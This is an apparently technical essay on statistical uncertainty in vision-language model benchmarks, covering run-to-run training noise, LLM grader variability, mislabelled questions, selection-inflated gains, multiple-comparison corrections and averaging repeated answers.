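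Even a correlation this weak matters when groups are large. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) tested models that predict how a video continues, not vision-language models, on 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Resampling whole videos instead of single trials made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. At the widest, the 27,000 trials gave about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones. With 38 trials per video, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.09. The same ρ with four questions per video would widen the interval by 13 per cent.

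Sometimes too few questions share an image for the grouping to matter. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) acknowledges that its intervals do not account for shared images. But each of its four samples of 1,000 questions contains between 908 and 1,000 different images. If no image appears more than twice in a sample, correcting for the grouping would widen the intervals by at most 9 per cent.

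## Noise from training runs, sampled answers, graders and wrong labels

The earlier sections covered how a finished model's score depends on the choice of questions. That is most of what a reader needs to judge whether one trained model is better than another. Someone choosing between two models to download doesn't need to know how either would have turned out if it had been trained again. But many papers claim that a training method is better, and their evidence is one model trained with the new method and one trained with the old. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, so the same method produces a slightly different model each time. To support a claim about a method, a gain has to exceed this run noise as well as question-sampling noise. Sampled answers and grading add further noise to both kinds of comparison.

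### Five training runs of the same recipe

SR's 2025 study measured run noise on 14 benchmarks with two open model families, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. For each setting, SR trained a model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. SR repeated the full training for LLaVA-1.5 but only the last stage for InternVL2.5, because the data for InternVL2.5's first stage are not public. The InternVL2.5 figures therefore probably understate the noise of a full training run.

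On most large benchmarks, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 to 0.4 points. It reached 3.09 points on MM-Vet and 4.22 on the 76 position questions of V* Bench. (The paper calls these figures "variance", but they are standard deviations. A variance is the square of one.)

| Benchmark | Questions | Model | Average score | SD, different seeds (points) | SD, same seed | Most that separate luck on each question could cause |
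|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, position | 76 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% | 4.22 | 0.75 | 5.7 |
| V* Bench, attribute | 115 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.7% | 2.25 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.7% | 1.08 | 0.58 | 3.2 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | InternVL2.5-8B | 39.9% | 3.09 | 1.06 | 3.3 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | InternVL2.5-2B | 82.8% | 1.44 | 1.88 | 0.6 |
| GQA | 12,578 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.6% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
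| SEED-Bench | 14,233 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.4% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

The variance from training runs adds to the variance from question sampling. If the choice of questions gives a score a standard deviation of 3 points and the training run gives it 4, the total standard deviation is 5 points, because 3² + 4² = 5².

However, the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), already includes part of the run noise. Two runs may differ only because each happens to get a few different borderline questions right. The formula covers this chance variation, and the last column of the table shows the largest spread that such variation could cause. The formula doesn't cover differences that affect many questions at once, such as one run learning to read diagrams better than another.

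On the V* position questions, the spread of 4.22 points is below the limit of 5.7. LLaVA-1.5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its five versions may have just guessed differently. The total standard error ranges from 5.7 points, if the formula already covers all the run noise, to 7.1, if it covers none. A model that scores 95% on these questions would probably vary much less from run to run. On ScienceQA, the spread of 1.44 points is more than twice the limit, so the runs probably differed in how well the model learned the material. The total standard error there is about 1.5 points instead of 0.6.

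McNemar's test can't account for noise between training runs, because it compares two finished models. On ScienceQA, the gap between two InternVL2.5-2B models trained with the same recipe has a standard deviation of about two points. If two such models disagreed on 20% of the questions, a two-point gap would be three standard errors, which is highly significant. The test would correctly show that one model is better than the other, even though both were trained the same way.

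When a paper trains one model per method, the gap between two methods has √2 times the run noise of a single score. For the V* position questions, this noise is 6.0 points. Run noise also matters on large benchmarks. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points, a gap between two single runs has to exceed 0.8 points to be significant, even before allowing for the choice of questions. SR notes that papers often credit gains of 0.5 to 1 point to architecture changes.

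### What five runs can and cannot establish

Training runs with the same seed still gave different scores, with a standard deviation on MM-Vet of 0.6 to 1.7 points, depending on the model. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences grow over thousands of training steps. SR also mentions jumps of up to 5% on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, but the same-seed table doesn't support this. The largest standard deviation in the table for DocVQA is 0.46 points, so the five scores behind it were at most 1.5 points apart.

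The drop from 4.22 to 0.75 points on the V* position questions suggests that the seed causes most of the noise, but something else probably also changed between the runs with different seeds and those with a fixed one. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 58.3% with different seeds and 55.3% with a fixed one, though neither group of runs had a standard deviation above 0.25 points.

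Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, so the true value behind the 4.22 could be anywhere from 2.5 to 12 points. SR concludes that run noise on MM-Vet grows with model size. With different seeds, the four InternVL2.5 models had standard deviations of 0.63, 0.80, 1.22 and 3.09 points, from smallest to largest model. With the same seed, the standard deviations fell with model size, from 1.65 to 1.25, 1.20 and 1.06. The trend SR reports may well be due to chance, given so few runs.

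SR tried to reduce the noise by changing how models answer multiple-choice questions. In the *cloze* format, the tester compares the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each option, instead of to the letters A to D. The standard deviation on ScienceQA fell from 0.62 to 0.29 points, but on SEED-Bench it rose from 0.32 to 0.82 points and accuracy fell by 18 points. The paper also reports an improvement on V* Bench, but the rows for the two formats are probably swapped, because the 47.96% listed for the cloze format matches the average of the ordinary format's results in the main table.

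### Sampled answers and temperature zero

A trained model can also give different answers to the same question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by picking at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. The *temperature* setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should give identical answers. In practice they sometimes differ, partly because of the hardware. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware among the sources of random variation in test results.

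Identical scores from repeated runs at temperature 0 don't show that an accuracy estimate is precise, because differences between questions also add variance. The LMMs-Eval documentation gives an invented example of two models with 80% accuracy, one with an "internal variance" of 0.05 and the other with 0.15. Internal variance is the part that comes from answering the same question again. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score at 80% accuracy is 0.16, and the rest comes from differences between questions.

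If the two models answered the same 191 questions repeatedly, their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second. But the standard error of a single pass is 2.9 points for both, because their total variance is the same. At temperature 0, the repeated scores would not vary, but if accuracy stayed at 80%, the standard error would still be 2.9 points, all of it from question sampling.

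LMMs-Eval describes the less stable model's accuracy as "luck", which is misleading. That model is less predictable on any one question, but a single pass measures its average accuracy just as precisely as the other's. (Averaging repeated answers helps it more, as a later section explains.)

Temperature 0 can also change what the test measures. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of picking the right option on each of 100 questions. Its sampled answers would score 60% on average, but at temperature 0 it would score 100%. A comparison is therefore fair only if both models run at the settings that the paper's claim covers.

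### How a language model grades the answers

Open-ended answers need a grader, and several small benchmarks use another language model. For MM-Vet, Yu and colleagues give GPT-4 the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and seven graded examples, but not the image. GPT-4 returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the benchmark score is the average times 100. In one of the examples, an equation has two solutions, and an answer that gives only one earns 0.5.

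LLaVA-Bench scores a model's answers relative to reference answers from a text-only GPT-4, which worked from a description of each image. GPT-4 is also the grader. It reads a text description of the image, the question and both answers, and rates each answer out of 10. The final score is the model's total as a percentage of the reference total, so noise in rating either answer affects the result.

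Yu and colleagues found that the scores GPT-4 gave varied even at temperature 0, so they had it grade every answer five times. The totals varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points, depending on the model. That is small compared with question-sampling noise, which is up to about three points for a model scoring 33%, but readers can easily mistake the published "±" for the whole uncertainty. Two versions of LLaVA-13B differed by less than one full answer out of 218, yet their published scores of 32.9 ± 0.1 and 32.5 ± 0.1 make the difference look clear.

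Other repeated-grading experiments give a similar picture:

- In *Remote Sensing-Oriented World Model* (2025), GPT-4o graded a whole benchmark five times. It gave identical scores to 88.2% of the samples, and no model changed rank.
- *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had a Gemini model grade 435 geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. The pass-or-fail result was the same all four times for 94.7% of the students. The least consistent criteria concerned a written proof.
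- In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), another Gemini model gave identical marks in all five repetitions at temperature 0. At 0.7, almost a third of the marks had a standard deviation above one point.
- *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) regraded medical answers with GPT-4.1 on another day. Some individual verdicts changed, but the overall results did not change significantly.

Random grading errors partly cancel over many questions, so they are usually a minor part of the total noise, but a grader's consistent biases remain. When GPT-4V scored above 90 on LLaVA-Bench, a developer replying to Yhyu13 in *Why is GPT4V exceeding high on LLaVA bench?* suggested answer length as one possible reason. GPT-4V's answers averaged 181 words, compared with 110 and 124 for two other models. If the grader is biased towards long answers, grading each answer five times won't remove the advantage this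 gives GPT-4V.

To check for such errors, Yu and colleagues compared several graders with human scores on 138 answers from one system. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's scores differed from the human scores by 0.042 on average, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.137 and GPT-3.5's by 0.178. Even GPT-4's differences could shift a total by 4.2 points if they all went in the same direction, but they probably partly cancel out.

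### When the grader changes

Yu and colleagues grade MM-Vet answers with a specific version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613. OpenAI scheduled that version to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and its later list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes it. Without this grader, nobody can score a new model on the same scale as the published MM-Vet results.

Changing the grader can move a score far more than repeating the grading does. *MIA-Bench* (2024), a test of following instructions about images, scored GPT-4o with four graders. The score was 91.0% with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 89.9% with the November version, 89.7% with the version then used in ChatGPT and 81.4% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader on a text-only benchmark, and the average score for the same answers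 fell from 3.36 to 2.48 out of 10.

Changing the grader can change models' rankings as well as their scores, because graders often differ in what they reward. *Beyond Raw Videos* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could rank the same methods differently. GPT-3.5 scored apologies so leniently that a stock "sorry" answer beat real models on a video benchmark's correctness score. *MMBench-Video* (2024) compared graders with two human raters on 100 questions. GPT-3.5's scores were further from the human ratings than GPT-4's, and they also varied more between versions of the model.

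A grader can change even if its name doesn't. In *Score change*, jh-parking reported that the same LLaVA-1.5 answers scored 31.1 in MM-Vet's online evaluator and about 28.3 a few weeks later. The reply attributed the drop to a problem with the copy of gpt-4-0613 hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. This is only one user's report, but the drop is equivalent to losing full credit on about six questions, and it is almost five times the largest spread that Yu and colleagues found.

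LMMs-Eval keeps old graders as defaults in its code because changing them would silently alter how benchmarks are scored. This keeps new scores comparable with published ones only while the old grader is still available. In February 2026, the LMMs-Eval documentation recommended GPT-5 mini as a replacement for GPT-4o, but OpenAI now plans to shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026, a month before it shuts down the last versions of GPT-4o. It is safer to save every model's answers and regrade them all with the same new grader.

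### Wrong labels

Even a perfectly consistent grader will mark a correct answer wrong if the reference answer, or label, is wrong. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, looked for such faults while building DatBench, a cleaned collection of 33 vision-language datasets. They took the questions that all 27 of their test models got wrong and had GPT-5.2 check each one against the image and the label. They removed a question if GPT-5.2 judged the label wrong, the question ambiguous or the image too coarse.

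| Dataset or group | Questions checked for unanimous failure | Removed for any of the three faults | Label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning (three sets) | 8,462 | 42.1% | 31.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 24.3% | 14.8% |
| ChartQA Pro | 1,948 | 17.2% | 9.8% |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| CountBench | 491 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Joshi and colleagues removed 3.0% of the whole collection. They attribute the high removal rate in spatial reasoning mainly to low resolution, but in their own counts, ambiguity and wrong labels are more common reasons.

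These rates could be too low, because the method misses any wrong label that at least one of the 27 models matched. They could also be too high, because GPT-5.2 had instructions to reject a question when in doubt, and some of the rejected questions may have been valid but hard.

A label error rate of 3% matters when the claimed gain is small. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, three of them with wrong labels, and a new model scores 82% against 80% for the old one. If both models answer those three questions correctly, the wrong labels lower both scores by three points and the gap is still two. But if the old model gives the true answer to one of them and the new model gives the wrong answer that matches the label, correcting that label leaves both models at 81%. In the extreme cases, correcting all three labels could put the old model four points ahead or the new one eight points ahead.

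Wrong labels cause bias that repeating the training, the answers or the grading doesn't remove. A larger benchmark doesn't remove it either if its makers mislabel questions at the same rate, just as it doesn't remove the bias from hand-picking questions. Small sets are easier to correct, because a researcher can check 100 labels by hand, starting with the questions on which the two models disagree.

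### Questions that need no image

Some questions have correct labels but don't test vision. A model can answer "What color is the toilet?" without the picture, because most toilets are white. Joshi and colleagues ran all 27 models without images and removed 54% of the questions because they could be answered that way. They removed 72% of general questions about images and 19% of spatial reasoning questions. For many open-ended sets, they removed a question if even one model answered it correctly, so these figures are well above what a single model would score.

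*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for eight open models. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the models scored 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it. On CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a picture, they scored 78.6% with the image and 9.5% without it.

SR trained LLaVA-1.5 without any images. The 7B version scored 27% on the attribute questions of V* Bench and 51% on the position questions, about what guessing would score, so V* Bench passes this check. On ScienceQA the same model scored 63%, compared with 69.5% with images, but about half of its test questions have no image.

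On a benchmark with many questions that need no image, a gain may come from a better language model instead of better vision, so a correct accuracy figure would not be enough to support a claim about vision. These questions also hide real improvements in vision. Suppose 72% of a benchmark's questions need no image and both models answer them equally well. A ten-point gain on the remaining questions then raises the total by only 2.8 points. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions that do need the image, detecting the gain takes about 560 questions from the full benchmark, compared with 155 if every question needed the image.

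## How choosing among results inflates gains

A measured gain is an unbiased estimate of the true gain only if the authors would have reported it whatever its size. In practice, significant comparisons are more likely to appear in a paper than non-significant ones, and a team that trains ten variants usually presents the one with the highest score. Both kinds of selection favour lucky results, so published gains are too large on average even if every measurement is correct.

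### Significant gains on a small benchmark

Suppose a new model is truly three points better than the old one and the two disagree on 20% of questions. On 191 questions, the size of V* Bench, the exaggeration works out as follows:

1. Measured gaps scatter around 3 points with a standard error of √((0.2 − 0.03²)/191), or 3.23 points.
2. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √(0.2/191), or 6.34 points.
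3. That threshold is 1.035 standard errors above the true gain, and about 15% of measured gaps exceed it. This is the power.
4. In a normal distribution, the values more than c standard errors above the centre have an average of φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)) standard errors above it, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the share of values below c. For c = 1.035 this is 1.55, so the significant gains average 3 + 1.55 × 3.23 = 8.0 points.

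On a benchmark of this size, no significant result can be close to the truth, because even the smallest one is more than twice the true gain. Larger sets reduce the exaggeration:

| Questions | Smallest significant gap (points) | Power | Average significant gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 10% | 10.9 |
| 191 | 6.3 | 15% | 8.0 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 32% | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 56% | 4.0 |
| 1,742 | 2.1 | 80% | 3.4 |

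Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They also define a Type S (sign) error, in which a significant result points in the wrong direction. In the example with 191 questions, significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 2.7, and just over 1% of them favour the worse model. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%. On V* Bench at 20% disagreement, power reaches 50% only for a true gain of about 6.3 points.

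In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that the true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, statistically significant results from a survey this size would overstate it by a factor of eight on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

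As in any power analysis, the assumed true gain has to come from outside the study. Using the measured gain of eight points would make the power appear to be about 70% instead of 15%. Card and colleagues applied the argument about exaggeration to language-model research and warned that publishing only significant findings from low-powered tests systematically distorts the literature.

The confidence interval can also mislead the reader. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that, among significant results, intervals contain the true value too rarely when power is below 50%. In the V* Bench example, the 95% intervals of the significant results contain the true gain of three points only about 80% of the time.

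*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues, in reply to Gelman and Carlin, that Type S and Type M error rates are of limited use for designing or interpreting studies. It favors reporting a bias-adjusted effect or the critical effect size, which is the smallest effect that would have been significant. The critical effect size is easier to use on a benchmark because it doesn't require a guess at the true gain. But a reader who learns that it is 6.3 points still needs some idea of plausible gains to judge whether significant results are likely to be inflated. For example, the 7.9 points that *Thinking Without Images* gained on V* Bench could reflect a true gain of eight points, or a true gain of three and some luck. Results on larger benchmarks would help to tell which.

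### The best of several variants

Choosing the best variant on the test set inflates its score even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose a team tests ten equally accurate variants on 191 questions, and any two of them disagree on 10% of the questions:

1. The measured gap between two variants has a standard deviation of √(0.1/191), or 2.29 points.
2. Assume that each score is the sum of a part common to all ten, which depends on how easy the questions are, and an independent part of its own. The common part cancels in a gap, which leaves two of the separate parts. Each therefore has a standard deviation of 2.29/√2, or 1.62 points.
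3. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant therefore scores about 1.54 × 1.62 = 2.5 points above the average of the ten.

With 100 variants, the excess would be 4.1 points. If the old model is just as accurate and also disagrees with each variant on 10% of questions, the best of the ten has about a 14% chance of a significant lead over it, compared with 2.5% for a single variant. Picking the best of several training runs has the same effect. With the spread that SR found between seeds on the position questions of V* Bench, the best of five runs would be about five points above average.

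The inflation is smaller when the variants make similar errors. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By the calculation above, that similarity would reduce the excess of the best of ten variants on 191 questions from 4.9 points to 3.0. Mania and colleagues offer this similarity as one reason why ImageNet scores held up on new test images after years of reuse. But ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, which would reduce the excess to only 0.2 points, so its record is weak evidence that V* Bench scores would hold up too.

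Their bounds also show that the bias can be much larger if a team uses the test results to design the next variant, for instance by combining the variants that happened to do well.

Readers often can't tell how many variants a team tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI systems, and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

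### How much leaderboards overstate the winner

A public leaderboard also selects the best of many models, even if each developer submits only one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this selection inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks, mostly of text and code. They drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. They repeated this thousands of times and rescaled the average excess to the full number of tasks.

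The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark of 988 tasks to 3.86 on one of 50. Factors other than the number of tasks also matter. Two customer-service benchmarks, Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom, each have 114 tasks and seven models, but the inflation was 2.2 points on Retail, where five models were too close to separate, and 0.2 on Telecom, where one model was clearly ahead.

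On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction doesn't cover variants that developers tried privately before submitting one.

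Halving the inflation takes about four times as many questions. Choosing the variant on one set of questions and measuring it on another needs fewer questions and removes this bias completely. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a version for prompt searches. After the search, they freeze a shortlist of prompts and split a separate pool of questions many times, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. They then average the results. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, reporting the winning prompt's own score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether tuning a prompt had helped.

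### Many benchmarks and sub-scores

Papers usually compare models on several benchmarks and often split each benchmark into sub-scores. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in k tests is 1 − 0.95^k. The table shows the case where the two models are equally accurate on every benchmark and sub-score. Its last column counts only false positives in favour of the new model.

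| Independent tests | Example of that many results | At least one false positive | At least one false gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One benchmark | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | The ten benchmarks of Lin and colleagues | 40% | 22% |
| 14 | MME's subtasks | 51% | 30% |
| 20 | Ten benchmarks with two sub-scores each | 64% | 40% |
| 33 | The datasets in DatBench | 82% | 57% |

At the 2% average false positive rate that Fagerland and colleagues found for the exact McNemar test, 20 tests would have a 33% chance of producing at least one.

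The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on it with a rule that is never less powerful. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced a more lenient one. In the following example, a new model has more wins than losses on all five benchmarks, and the p-values come from the exact test:

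| Benchmark | Wins and losses | p | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 10 and 1 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 9 and 1 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 13 and 4 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 8 and 5 | 0.58 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four gains are significant. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01 and keeps only A.

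Holm's procedure goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left, which is five for the first, four for the second, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit. A and B pass and C fails, so two gains remain significant. The chance of one or more false positives is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with the largest p-value and compares the i-th smallest of k p-values with a limit of 0.05 × i/k. E and D fail, but C passes, so the procedure accepts C and every result with a smaller p-value, for a total of three gains. It gives a weaker guarantee, that on average at most 5% of the accepted results are false, and the original proof assumes that the tests are independent.

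The Holm procedure suits a paper that names the benchmarks on which its model is better, because each one is a separate claim. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is better for exploring dozens of sub-scores, where a few false leads do little harm. Neither is needed for a single main benchmark that the authors chose beforehand.

Both corrections reduce false positives, but they also reduce power and make the gains that pass more exaggerated. With 20 tests, the strictest limit is 0.0025. A benchmark with 80% power to detect some gain at the 5% level has only about 41% power at this limit, and would need 1.9 times as many questions to get back to 80%. In the exact test, the minimum lead needed to pass rises from six questions to ten. For the true three-point gain on 191 questions, power falls from 15% to about 2%, and the gains that pass the stricter limit average 11 points.

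Holm's procedure recovers some of the power that the Bonferroni correction loses. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. The Bonferroni correction detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 57% of the time. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined 15 comparisons from a trial of heart-attack treatments. Three were significant under the Bonferroni correction and four under their own procedure, including the reduction in deaths.

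### Which benchmarks to report

No correction can account for tests that a paper leaves out. Stevens, in *On Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected the published scores of small vision-language models and concluded that developers do not agree on which benchmarks are most meaningful. They variously test chart and document reading, hallucination, perception and, less often, reasoning. This disagreement may be honest, since a company that builds document readers has little reason to report landmark recognition. But it lets developers choose which results to report, and readers can't easily notice a missing one. *GardenBench* (2026) says that companies often publish their own evaluations selectively.

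Selective reporting can show a gain where none exists. Suppose a team compares a new model with an equally accurate baseline on 20 benchmarks of 191 questions each, and the two disagree on 20% of questions. If the team reports only the ten benchmarks most favourable to the new model, the average gain will be about 2.5 points, and the new model will lead on nearly all ten.

A partial defence is to look at benchmarks that a paper's authors didn't choose alone. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in the headline tables of leading developers' release reports and kept those that appeared in at least two. A reader can similarly list the benchmarks that reports on competing models share and check whether a new paper skips any of them.

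### Many small gains can be strong evidence

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* warns that gains of a few per cent are more plausibly due to overfitting than to real progress, and that researchers risk "hill-climbing on noise". That is too sweeping if it means small gains can never be convincing, because gains too small to be significant on any one benchmark can be strong evidence together, provided researchers report every benchmark they ran.

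Suppose a new model has 23 wins and 17 losses on each of ten 200-question benchmarks. Each gain is three points, with an exact p-value of 0.43. Pooling the benchmarks gives 230 wins and 170 losses on 2,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.003. The pooled gain is still three points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.0 points.

Adding up wins and losses gives every question equal weight, so a large set such as SEED-Bench would drown out V* Bench. To give each benchmark equal weight instead, an analyst averages the gaps. For J benchmarks with paired standard errors s₁ to s_J, the average gap has

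SE = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_J²) / J

Both methods assess the average gain on the benchmarks tested. A claim about other benchmarks must also account for how much the gain varies between benchmarks. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) describes older tests by Demšar that treat each benchmark's gap as a single observation, for example in a paired t-test.

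Another option is Fisher's method, which combines p-values instead of gaps. It is less suitable for small, consistent gains, such as those in the example with ten benchmarks, where it gives p = 0.06. Also, a significant result would show only that the new model is better on at least one benchmark.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) presents a small vision-language model for phones. The model beat LFM2.5-VL-450M, a competitor of similar size, on 16 of 17 benchmarks. If each benchmark were a fair coin toss, a result this lopsided would have a p-value of 0.0003. The final model merges several specialised models that the team selected on separate validation data, so there is less concern that the team chose the best of many candidates by their benchmark scores. Selective reporting is also an unlikely explanation, because if the two models were equally good, the team would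 have had to try about 32 benchmarks to find 16 leads.

### Why several benchmarks are not independent

The coin-toss calculation treats the 17 results as independent, but benchmarks can share questions or images. Dror and colleagues treat two datasets as independent if they share no examples and neither is a transformation of the other. The two resolutions of HR-Bench fail this condition, as do a total score and its sub-scores. In a simulation of 100 tests with no real effect, where about two thirds of the tests were correlated, Fisher's method gave a false alarm 23% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while a Bonferroni-based method did so 4.6% of the time.

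Benchmarks that share no questions can still measure the same skill. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports significant redundancy among more than 20 multimodal benchmarks, based on results from hundreds of models. A model that gets better at reading text will probably gain on all three of DocVQA, TextVQA and OCRBench. These gains are real, but they are evidence of one improvement. If the correlation between benchmark results were 0.3, then by the design-effect formula 17 benchmarks would give about as much evidence of a general improvement as three independent ones.

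When a claim is about a training method, the results on all benchmarks depend on the same training runs. Suppose luck in training shifts the gap between two models by the same amount on every benchmark, with a standard deviation of one point. In the example with 2,000 questions, the standard error of the pooled gain then rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points, and p rises from 0.003 to 0.03. Adding benchmarks can't bring the standard error below one point, but training each model several times can.

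## Getting more information from few questions

Asking a model the same question several times makes its score depend less on chance in any single answer. It requires no new questions, which helps when experts have to write or check each one. But it removes only part of the noise in a score, and how much it removes varies between models and benchmarks.

### Variance between and within questions

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly, a 60% chance on a second and a 30% chance on a third. Its average accuracy is 60%, so one answer to a randomly chosen question has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This variance has two parts:

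- The three chances differ from their average by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the variance between questions is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06.
- Repeated answers to a question with chance x have variance x(1 − x), which is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.21 here. The average variance within questions is 0.18.

If the model answers each of n questions K times and each question's score is the average of its K answers, then

SE = √((variance between questions + variance within questions/K)/n)

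Ten answers per question reduce the total in the example from 0.24 to 0.078, but no number of answers can bring it below 0.06.

The benefit of collecting several answers per question depends on how much the model's answers to the same question vary. For the two invented models in the LMMs-Eval documentation, a single pass over 191 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points. Collecting very many answers per question would reduce that to 2.4 points for the steadier model and 0.7 for the other.

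As with HR-Bench's rotated options, the analyst has to calculate the standard error from the question averages. Treating the ten answers to each question as independent, which Miller warns against, would give a standard error of 0.9 points for both models, but the correct figure for the steadier model is 2.5 points.

### What repeated answers do for a comparison

For two models, the part that remains is the variance between questions of the difference in their average scores. The minimum detectable gain is

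2.80 × √((variance of the difference between questions + both models' variances within questions/K)/n)

Miller's example has 198 questions, with the same spread of difficulty and the same correlation of 0.5 as his rule of 1,000 questions. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5, but these figures also use the mistaken variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12. With the correct variance, which the table uses, the minimum detectable gain falls from 12.9 points to 6.8, and it approaches 5.7 points instead of 6.6 as K grows indefinitely.

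| Answers per question | Minimum detectable gain on 198 questions (points) | Questions needed to detect three points | Answers needed from each model to detect three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 3,634 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 2,180 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 1,454 | 5,800 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1,017 | 10,200 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 756 | 75,600 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 727 | – |

The last column shows that a new question always adds more information than another answer to an old one. Averaging repeated answers makes sense when new questions are hard to get but answers are easy to generate, as is usually the case on a small expert benchmark. Most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions.

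Averaged scores are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired standard error and the permutation test still do. The two models' averages must still differ on at least six questions for the gap to be significant in a two-sided permutation test, no matter how many repetitions are averaged.

### How large each part is in practice

Miller's variances are assumptions, but Wang (2025) measured these variances in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using many text and code benchmarks and all pairs of models with similar accuracy. In these comparisons, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Wang attributes this to the similarity of current models, for which the same questions tend to be hard.

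HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how pairing and averaging work together. For models with about 50% accuracy, Wang calculates that a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test with single answers. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. (Wang calls this the minimum detectable difference, but it is the smallest significant gap. A true gain would have to be about 3 to 6 points for 80% power.)

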